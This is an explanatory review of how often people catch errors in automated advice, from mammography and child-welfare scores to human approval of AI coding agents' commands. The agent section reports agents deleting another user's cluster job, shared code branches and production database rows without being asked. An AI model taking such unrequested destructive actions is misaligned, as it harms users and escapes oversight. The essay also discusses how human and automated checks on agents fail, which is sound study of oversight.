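Most experiments last at most a few hours, whereas people at work may use the same tool for years. Monitoring can get worse even within a session. Parasuraman and colleagues found that constant reliability began to impair monitoring after about 20 minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman found that participants who had other tasks were more likely to notice the failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten, while those who only had to monitor the engines did equally well in both. These results can't show whether attention keeps falling for months or levels off after an hour.

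Long use of AI might also weaken the skill that a reviewer needs when the AI is wrong. Sánchez found only one study that tested this directly, by Budzyń and colleagues, on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced an AI tool, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after. If doctors find fewer growths by themselves, they will probably also find fewer of the ones that the AI misses. However, the study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

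Experience could instead teach people where a tool goes wrong, but only if they find out about its mistakes. Sánchez describes a case in which they apparently didn't. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. A check of 38,455 hospital stays then showed that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, which made it hard to judge how often it was wrong overall.

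Longer exposure therefore seems more likely to raise the miss rate than to lower it. The evidence is limited to half-hour sessions and one before-and-after study in a single country.

### Stakes and accountability

Real consequences should make people more careful, which means a larger $k$ in the formula above. If the official treats an uncaught error as 49 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the best criterion at a 2% error frequency falls to zero, and the miss rate drops from 70% to 12%. The miss rate would be the same if half of the recommendations were wrong and the official treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

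Experiments with rewards support the idea that higher stakes improve detection. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. But prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two were opposed. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people's own motivation can also help. None of these experiments had stakes comparable to missing a cancer, so the effect of real stakes could be larger.

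Accountability differs from stakes because a person can face serious consequences without having to explain a decision. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not held accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more identification errors only if they were not held accountable.

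The evidence that accountability reduces errors is weaker for professionals. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) gave pilots airline-style cockpit tasks and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Similarly, students in Skitka's flight simulation who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and commission errors (0.66). Imposing accountability may not have helped the pilots because people who do a dangerous job already feel responsible, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so, a miss rate measured in students would be too high for pilots at work, while one measured in pilots might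 be about right.

Accountability can also make people follow the AI. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after accepting a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a right one. Two of the radiologists tested by Kim and colleagues said they would, for legal reasons, follow up a finding they doubted. If doctors at a hospital fear being sued for rejecting right recommendations more than for accepting wrong ones, they could make more commission errors than people in a laboratory, where nobody can sue. On balance, stakes and accountability probably lower the miss rate, but most of the evidence comes from studies of students.

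### Evidence to check against

The students in Skitka's study could check the aid at a glance against gauges they knew to be right. Few workplaces offer evidence that is so quick to check and so reliable. A benefits official who doubts a recommendation may have to telephone an employer or wait for a bank statement, which may itself be out of date. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that people corrected AI suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort, so the miss rate should be higher where checking takes more work.

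People in some workplaces have better evidence than participants in a laboratory study. A radiologist may have the patient's earlier scans and medical history, which a set of test images may not include. A doctor at work can examine the patient again or order another test, but the physicians tested by Qazi and colleagues had only written cases and an average of 12.5 minutes for each.

The form of the AI's output also matters. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Perhaps the physicians could not tell when to take its advice, but the trial didn't test this. If that is the reason, a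 miss rate measured with marked images is weak evidence about the miss rate in a workplace that uses a chatbot.

Reviewers may also fail to use the evidence they have. In a second experiment, Skitka told some students they must verify every directive and displayed the word "Verify" with each directive for half the participants. Neither measure reduced errors. Better evidence at work should lower the miss rate only if reviewers look at it, so this difference can raise or lower the rate depending on the job.

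### Knowing about the test

People in an experiment know that someone is measuring their performance, and they often know, or soon guess, that the experimenter has planted errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but did not shrink the prevalence effect. If being observed helps, unobserved reviewers at work will miss more errors than participants do.

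Becker and colleagues' first experiment suggests how expecting errors might affect detection. Students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T. For some students, these were mixed with 50 extra trials that all contained a T and were followed by feedback. The extra trials raised the share with a T to 25%, and these students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials. A later experiment suggested that the extra trials helped by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. But the benefit depended on how closely the extra targets matched the real ones. Extra trials with Ts did little for students who also had to find an occasional O.

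Participants in an experiment where 30% of the advice is wrong get such reminders all the time. A reviewer whose AI system hardly ever errs gets almost none unless the employer supplies them, as some do. For example, many countries require airports to project images of fictitious weapons into scans of travellers' bags. Screeners get immediate feedback after detecting one, so their daily work resembles a test.

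Kunar notes that artificial conditions may also lead radiologists to send too many or too few cases for follow-up. Participants who know that no patient is waiting may make less effort because the stakes are lower. Still, being observed and expecting errors both improve performance in the laboratory, so their absence should raise the miss rate at work. The best evidence for the effect of expecting errors comes from students looking for letters, a task quite different from an official's reading of a benefits claim.

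### Which errors the experimenter chose

An experimenter can produce almost any miss rate by planting easier or harder errors. Without an aid, Skitka's students missed 3% of the critical events, while the readers tested by Taib and colleagues missed 29% of the unmarked cancers.

Errors planted in a study may be easier or harder to recognise than those a real tool makes. In one of her experiments, Kunar pasted cancers from four cases onto healthy mammograms and made sure that each was easy to recognise once someone looked at it. This is a good way to test whether people look, but real tools may fail on cases that are also hard for people, and a reviewer could then look straight at the problem without recognising it. Pesapane and colleagues deliberately planted plausible errors. Reviewers in a workplace should do better than the readers in that study if their AI makes absurd mistakes, and worse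 if its mistakes are subtler than the planted ones.

Some workplace errors can't be seen in a single case. Sánchez recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for illness, and because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, it passed over many of them. In the auditors' simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse reviewing one patient's score could not have seen this flaw. Case-by-case review could miss close to 100% of such errors, but experiments that plant visible mistakes in individual cases won't measure that miss rate.

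The choice of planted errors can make a laboratory rate much too high or much too low. Researchers can find out which only by comparing the planted errors with a sample of the system's real ones.

### Second readers and supervisors

Many experiments test people alone, but at work a colleague or supervisor may look at the same case. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of errors and a second reviewer with the same miss rate rechecks every case. If their misses were independent, 16% of errors would get past both.

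Calculations that assume two people check independently can overstate the benefit of adding a second person. Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the co-pilot helped to monitor the displays while also doing multiplication problems. The second person made no significant difference to omission errors or to the number of wrong directives followed. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong directives (54%), a rate that would fall to about 29% if two people checked independently. Only training about automation bias helped. Students who received it followed 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after the normal instructions, but they made no fewer omission errors.

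The co-pilots had other work to do, so the experiment may understate what a dedicated second reader could achieve. But sharing a task can make each person less careful. In an experiment Skitka cites, people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

Kunar reports that two people who searched the same mammogram missed fewer cancers, whether they sat together or worked in separate rooms. But Becker and colleagues call the wider evidence from visual search inconclusive, because other researchers found that a second searcher did not reduce the prevalence effect. In a workplace, a supervisor who reviews only the cases that an official has flagged will never see an error that the official accepted. Independent second readers should lower the miss rate, but the combined rate will probably be higher than the product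 of the two readers' miss rates.

### Adding up the differences

Rare errors, long exposure and the absence of a test raise the miss rate at work above the laboratory's, while higher stakes and independent second readers lower it. The available evidence and the choice of errors can raise or lower it. Counting the factors on each side doesn't show whether the overall rate is higher or lower, because one large effect can outweigh several small ones.

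Just two of the differences, how often recommendations are wrong and how much uncaught errors matter, can make the miss rate at work either higher or lower than in the laboratory. Suppose the benefits official takes part in an experiment where 30% of recommendations are wrong, and treats uncaught errors and wrongful rejections as equally bad. With the best criterion, the official misses 22% of the errors. At the office, only 2% of recommendations are wrong, but uncaught errors matter more. If the official regards them as ten times as bad as wrongful rejections, the miss rate rises to 32%. If the official regards them as 50 times as bad, it falls to 12%. The two settings give the same rate when uncaught errors at the office are regarded as 21 times as bad.

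Real people don't follow the formula exactly, and nobody has measured the factor for benefits officials. Workplaces also differ from laboratories in fatigue, the presence of colleagues and the mix of errors, so we can't tell by reasoning alone whether the laboratory rate is too high or too low.

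## Do people catch more or fewer errors at work than in the laboratory?

The most direct way to find out would be to give reviewers the same wrong AI outputs twice, once in a laboratory and once hidden in their ordinary work. Published studies have each done part of this. Three mammography studies compared readings of the same images in a clinic and in a test session, but they measured how well radiologists find cancer, not how they respond to automated advice. Research on computer-aided mammography, a child welfare hotline and an alert for blood clots recorded how people at work responded to an automated aid, but none of it included a matching laboratory session, so its results can only be compared with experiments on other people and other cases.

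In the strongest of the mammography comparisons, radiologists missed far more at work than in the laboratory. The evidence on reliance is mixed, and the hotline staff resisted wrong advice much better than most laboratory results would suggest.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

Evans and colleagues tested whether radiologists overlook cancers because cancers are rare. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into routine screening at a US hospital, spreading them over nine months so that about 1% of cases had cancer instead of the usual 0.3%. The planted images carried fictitious names, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising one. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, in which half of the cases had cancer.

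The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the clinic's miss rate is wide, from about 19% to 44%. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible. Each was found by at least one laboratory reader, and seven were found by all six.

Evans and colleagues attribute the gap to the rarity of cancer in the clinic. They argue that motivation can't explain it, since radiologists should try harder for a real patient than for a test. The radiologists wrongly recalled (asked back for more tests) 27% of the healthy women in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. Laboratory experiments on prevalence suggest that the only effect of rarity would be to make the radiologists less willing to report a cancer. In that case, a drop in false alarms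 from 27% to 20% would have gone with a rise in misses from 12% to about 17%, but the radiologists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic.

On these figures, the radiologists' sensitivity $d'$ was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the laboratory. With so few cases, some of the difference may be due to chance. If the drop is real, it had a cause other than reluctance to report, perhaps interruptions, tiredness or shorter searches.

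The images had marks from computer-aided detection software, but the comparison doesn't separate the cancers that the software marked from those it didn't. The 30% is therefore a rate of missed cancers, and we don't know how many of them were omission errors.

In *The "laboratory" effect*, by contrast, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) found that nine experienced radiologists performed significantly better, on average, in the clinic than in the laboratory. In the laboratory, the radiologists reread mammograms that they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of them had read there. They also differed less from one another in the clinic.

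Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten screening readers in New South Wales reread images from their own past work. Their results weakly support those of Evans and colleagues. Median accuracy was higher in the test than in the original clinical reports, but specificity hardly changed and the gains in sensitivity were not statistically significant.

The studies' different outcome measures don't resolve the conflict between their results. Evans and colleagues emphasise misses, whereas Gur and colleagues looked at sensitivity and specificity together. But Evans and colleagues also found worse performance in the clinic than in the laboratory on $d'$, which takes false alarms into account.

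Soh and colleagues suggest that the radiologists tested by Gur and colleagues had more information in the clinic, because they had computer-aided detection there and not in the laboratory. Its absence probably made little difference to their laboratory results, since *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 625,625 mammograms from US practice and found no benefit from the software. A woman's earlier mammograms may matter more. When Soh and colleagues withheld them, readers' test decisions agreed somewhat less with their clinical ones (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.72 and 0.73 when they had them). The difference is small, given that readers who took the same test twice agreed with themselves only at 0.77.

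The choice of cases could have a much larger effect. Soh and colleagues designed each reader's set of 200 to contain 10 cancers that the reader had caught, 10 that the reader had missed but colleagues had caught, 20 false alarms and 160 correct all-clears. Five of the ten sets fell short of 10 missed cancers. In a full set, this design fixes the reader's clinical sensitivity at 50%. If the reader would typically catch 80% of such cancers and missed these 10 through bad luck, they would catch about 16 of the 20 on a second reading, up from 10, without having become any better at detecting cancer. Five other readers who read one of the full sets twice had a median sensitivity of 70% each time, which fits this explanation.

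A set made up mostly of cancers that the clinic had caught would likewise overstate the clinic's performance. If the sets that Gur and colleagues used were weighted toward such cancers, selection alone could have produced their result. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem because both of their readings were new. Some of the cancers in their study came from mammograms that a radiologist had previously reported as normal, but this made the cases harder in both settings. Their study therefore deserves the most weight of the three, even though it is based on one hospital and 15 missed cancers.

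### Computer-aided detection in routine use

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs follow-up. US regulators approved it in 1998. Lehman and colleagues report that by 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Because CAD was used so widely, it provides an unusually large test of whether laboratory results with an automated aid hold in practice.

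In the laboratory study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, CAD made radiologists readier to recall women but barely improved their ability to tell which ones had cancer. The 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found after a negative screening result. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, and 17 of the 19 improved. They also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings instead of 17%. Those rates put $d'$, which measures how well the radiologists distinguished women with cancer from healthy women, at 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it.

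In practice, even the increase in cancers found disappeared. Lehman and colleagues linked mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists, to cancer registries. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain the result.

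Part of the reason may be that marks are seldom useful. In the laboratory study, the software made 340 marks and picked out 16 of the 31 cancers, so roughly one mark in 20 pointed to a cancer that screening had missed. According to Lehman and colleagues, the most optimistic view of CAD is that it would let radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened. To find it, they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists who dismiss that many marks will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

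In a separate comparison, the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without missed 16.7% of cancers with it and 10.4% without it, which suggests omission errors. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this is a subgroup result and the clinics with CAD may have differed from those without it in other ways. They also cite an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions if CAD had not marked them.

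By a rough calculation, omission errors could account for the whole loss. The NHS readers tested by Taib and colleagues missed 32 percentage points more of the unmarked cancers with AI than without it. If CAD left a fifth of cancers unmarked and made no difference to the rest, an effect of that size would lower overall sensitivity by 6.4 points, close to the 6.3 points the 107 radiologists lost. The one-fifth figure is an assumption chosen for illustration, so the calculation does not measure how common omission errors are in practice. They could, however, be as common as in that laboratory study and still lower overall sensitivity by only about 6 points.

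*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial involving 31,057 women in routine screening. The trial compared one reader using computer-aided detection with two readers working without it, so it can't show whether a single reader misses more or fewer cancers with the software than without it.

The figures from US practice also suggest that the planted cases in the Evans study were harder than usual. Radiologists using CAD in ordinary practice recalled about 8% of women without cancer and missed about 15% of the cancers that came to light within a year or before the next screening. In the Evans study, radiologists recalled 20% of the planted cases without cancer and missed 30% of the planted cancers. Ordinary practice may look better than it is, because a missed cancer that surfaces after the follow-up period doesn't count as a miss.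 Still, 30% probably overestimates how often radiologists miss cancers in general, even if the gap between the clinic and the laboratory is real.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect of a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing these workers a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from its records on the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18 on the same scale, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

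Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault made the software sometimes read a zero where the records contained something else. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The fault let them study wrong advice about real children, which they could not ethically have created in a trial.

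Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of the cases wrongly given that label. If those wrongly labelled investigations were counted as commission errors, the rate would be close to the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's students followed. However, a directive that contradicted the gauges in the flight simulation was certainly wrong, whereas a child whose score should have been 17 instead of 18 may well need a visit. Workers also investigated about 45% of the reports on which they had a choice, both before and after the tool was introduced, so they would presumably have investigated many of the wrongly labelled cases without the label.

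The scores that were too low are a better test, because they could have led workers to overlook a child at risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only around 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, the two shares would have been the same. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated a roughly constant share whatever score appeared, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Skitka's students, by contrast, missed 41% of the events that their aid did not flag.

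Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored cases, except among the highest displayed scores.

They had paid some attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones. The chance of investigation rose from 58% to 71% for cases whose recalculated score would have made investigation mandatory.

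De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several explanations for why the workers did so well. The workers still heard the call and could still look up the county's records, which contained the correct information even when the score did not reflect it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well, which can't be determined from the retrospective data.

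The tool also displayed a score without the information behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing this information might have helped workers spot the zeros, or might have made them less likely to open the original records.

All of this assumes that the recalculated score is the right answer, but the score is only the same imperfect model's prediction of whether a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another report. A worker may have good reasons to investigate that the model doesn't take into account, such as what the caller described. Investigating a low-scoring case, or not investigating a high-scoring one, is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

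Recalculation also used records that had changed since the call. For example, the county may have identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. Suppose a worker opens an investigation because a call sounds alarming, and the investigators then discover that an adult with a long record lives in the home. The recalculated score goes up, and the worker appears to have corrected a score that was too low, although the score was correct at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes affected the scores less than the fault did. If they are wrong, some of the workers' apparent skill at correcting low scores comes from changes in the records.

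Outcomes after the investigations provide some independent support. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers were choosing cases with real problems. But no social worker visited the families the hotline screened out, so the study can't show how many at-risk children the workers missed.

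### Five years of alerts for blood clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The scans come from a hospital system that introduced an AI alert in stages from 2019 to 2022, and about 63,000 of them were taken after the alert was introduced. When the AI flags a clot, it displays an orange alert and a heat map of the suspicious region. The radiologist usually has the scan open already, so the alert works more as a second check than as advance warning.

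Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give two main explanations for the fall. The radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun checking them less carefully. Worry about liability for a missed clot could also have made them more willing to agree with a flag, whatever they believed.

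The rejection rate can't separate these explanations, because it is measured over all of the AI's flags, while a miss rate is measured over only the false ones. The table gives the minimum number of wrong decisions by reviewers per 100 flags, assuming the share of false flags was the same in both years.

| False flags per 100 | Real clots rejected in the first year (30 rejections) | False flags accepted in the second year (12 rejections) | Second-year miss rate on false flags |
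|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | At least 18 | Possibly none | 0% or more |
| 20 | At least 10 | At least 8 | 40% or more |
| 30 | Possibly none | At least 18 | 60% or more |

If 12% of the AI's flags were false, the radiologists could have gone from rejecting many real clots to making no mistakes. If 30% were false, they could have gone from making no mistakes to accepting most of the false flags.

The share of false flags may also have changed. Whether radiologists were learning or deferring, a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% would by itself have added about two positive diagnoses per 100 scans to a base of about ten, but the share of scans diagnosed as positive did not discernibly change. Perhaps the AI system raised fewer doubtful flags in later years, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe its core functionality as consistent. The radiologists also changed, and those who signed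 reports after the alert arrived had more years of experience on average.

Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the AI's flag. The radiologist reading the new scan and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65% of these cases and that there was one in 31%. Some of the 31% were probably wrongful rejections, though a clot can also form between scans. The percentages come from a few dozen patients at most, and they cover only rejected flags, so they don't show how many false flags radiologists accepted.

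Individual radiologists differed widely. Even after five years, some rejected about half of the AI's flags. The median radiologist eventually rejected none, but this may reflect how few flags each radiologist saw rather than blind acceptance. A radiologist with a typical workload of five or six of these scans a month would see about seven flags a year, and one who rejects 12% of flags would have about a 41% chance of rejecting none of the seven.

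How often people agree with the AI is also a poor measure of how closely they looked at its evidence. Radiologists who moved the cursor over the flagged image in about 8% of alerts accepted 81% of the flags, as did those who moved it there in about 45%. Those in between, at 26%, accepted the most, at 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suspect that the 8% group was skipping the alerts and relying on its own judgement, while the 45% group was examining the AI's evidence and finding faults.

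The high acceptance in later years contrasts with an experiment in which radiologists gave AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, hired 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimates of the probability of disease. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. They moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough.

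Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of a disease at 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 16. The correct odds are then 4 to 1, or an 80% probability. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only 4 (the square root of 16) and arrives at 50%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect". They found that participants also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. In effect, participants counted some of the evidence twice.

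People can underweight AI on average and still make some mistakes because they follow it. In the experiment, AI assistance improved accuracy when the AI's predictions were confident but reduced it when they were uncertain. So the results don't rule out the kind of automation bias that Dratsch and colleagues found with mammograms, where the AI's advice was a definite category rather than a probability.

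The hospital's first year, when the rejection rate was 30%, looks more like the experiment than its later years do. In both, people were using an unfamiliar tool. If familiarity caused the change at the hospital, experiments on newcomers will underestimate how readily people accept AI output, including wrong output, after a year or two of use. But the contrast between the experiment and the later years may have nothing to do with familiarity, because the experiment covered several chest conditions and displayed probabilities, while the hospital's tool gave a yes-or-no alert for one condition.

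## How often do people stop an AI agent's dangerous actions?

Radiologists and hotline workers decide what to do with an opinion they receive, whereas people who use an AI agent to write software decide whether the agent may act. The agent writes and runs code by itself, but at certain points it stops and shows a permission prompt, where the user can approve or reject a particular command, file change or connection to an outside service. If the user approves a harmful command, it may do damage within a second.

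An agent can take a dangerous action without being malicious or hacked. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent, asked to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), tried to delete the copies on the shared server.

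### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people catch dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers, described in a chart caption as "paid developers", for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

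Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6% and a miss rate of 86.4%, each with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the overall rate depends on how long the sessions were.

Anthropic was comparing human review with its own automated check, which blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check stopped 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers stopped six that it had allowed. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and it gives no examples of the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Small flaws in the design can't explain such a wide gap, but the comparison is with typical reviewers, not careful ones. In an earlier post, Anthropic conceded that switching to the automated check was arguably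 a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Tiredness or habit may well explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking quickly from the start.

The published results also leave out how often the testers rejected safe commands. Actual users of Claude Code reject about 3% of all prompts. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, so if the testers rejected prompts about as often as those users do, the 5% of dangerous commands they caught late in a session was barely better than chance.

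People without a software background did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In one condition, 34 of them approved or rejected each of 18 actions by a simulated agent that handled their email, travel and money. They let through 40% of the actions that went beyond the task and rejected only 6% of the actions that the task required.

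Several differences could explain the gap between 40% and 86%. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one such prompt in a whole session. Laboratory research on rare targets suggests that this difference alone would make people more willing to reject actions. The 18 prompts also described each action in plain language, including any money or recipient involved, and were too few to cause much fatigue.

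The two experiments also differed in what counted as an error. The participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight in 30 of 34 cases, perhaps because they welcomed it, but approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling in only seven. Leaving out the airport call lowers the miss rate from 40% to 32%.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many approve them reflexively. But attentive reviewers also approve nearly everything when few outputs are wrong, as in the benefits office, so the 97% doesn't confirm the 86%.

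Let $R$ be the share of prompts that users reject and $e$ the share that are dangerous. With $m$ and $FA$ again the miss rate and the false-alarm rate,

$$R = e(1-m) + (1-e)\,FA$$

The usage data supply $R = 0.03$, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. Since users can't catch more dangerous prompts than they reject in total, $e(1-m)$ is at most 0.03, and so

$$m \ge 1 - \frac{0.03}{e}$$

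This gives a positive lower bound on the miss rate only when $e$ is above 3%. At or below 3%, any miss rate from 0% to 100% fits the data. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 prompts, of which users reject 300.

| Dangerous prompts in 10,000 | Rejections if users catch all of them | Rejections if users catch none | Possible miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 10 dangerous, 290 safe | 300 safe | 0% to 100% |
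| 100 (1%) | 100 dangerous, 200 safe | 300 safe | 0% to 100% |
| 300 (3%) | 300 dangerous, none safe | 300 safe | 0% to 100% |
| 1,000 (10%) | Impossible with 300 rejections | 300 safe | 70% to 100% |

Nobody has published the share of Claude Code prompts that are dangerous, but it is probably well under 3%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model to classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, including ordinary actions such as emailing a customer. This figure is only a rough guide, because those agents differ from Claude Code and reversible actions can also do damage. If it is roughly right, we can't infer anything about the miss rate from the approval rate.

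Many of the rejections behind the 3% figure may have little to do with danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user who rejects a harmless command because the agent is solving the wrong problem adds to $R$ without stopping anything dangerous.

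An earlier Anthropic post reported an approval rate of 93%. Even if the rise since then is real, it is as hard to interpret as the radiologists' growing acceptance of blood-clot alerts.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands. They may do so, since a plan is written in ordinary sentences and there is only one to read. But users also reject plans to ask for changes, which a first plan often needs. If users wanted to change 39% of plans and 3% of commands, equally careful reading of both would produce these rejection rates.

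The 97% also covers only the prompts that users see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and about half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Nobody reviews the commands that run this way, so they don't count towards the approval rate or a failure rate per reviewed decision. An organisation that wants to know how many bad actions its staff fail to stop has to count these unreviewed commands separately.

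People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it as it works. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The company sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That could work well when an agent goes off course slowly, but it can't stop a command that deletes something immediately.

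### Harm in flagged sessions

A third set of figures seems to measure harm directly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, including only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

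Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary use. Across all sessions, manual approval could even have the lower rate of serious harm. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automated ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones would contain serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, or how much harm the unflagged ones contained.

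Users also chose which mode to work in. If people keep manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage, their sessions will contain more serious harm even if they review well. A miss rate can't be calculated from these sessions, since that would require counting the harmful commands users stopped as well as those they approved.

### Checks that could not find the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded in detail what 36 people did before approving a coding agent's work, which a log of approvals doesn't show. Each person worked with the agent on six short Python tasks. On two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. On two others, it failed the automatic tests, with a comment that pointed out the problem. On the last two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements.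 The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

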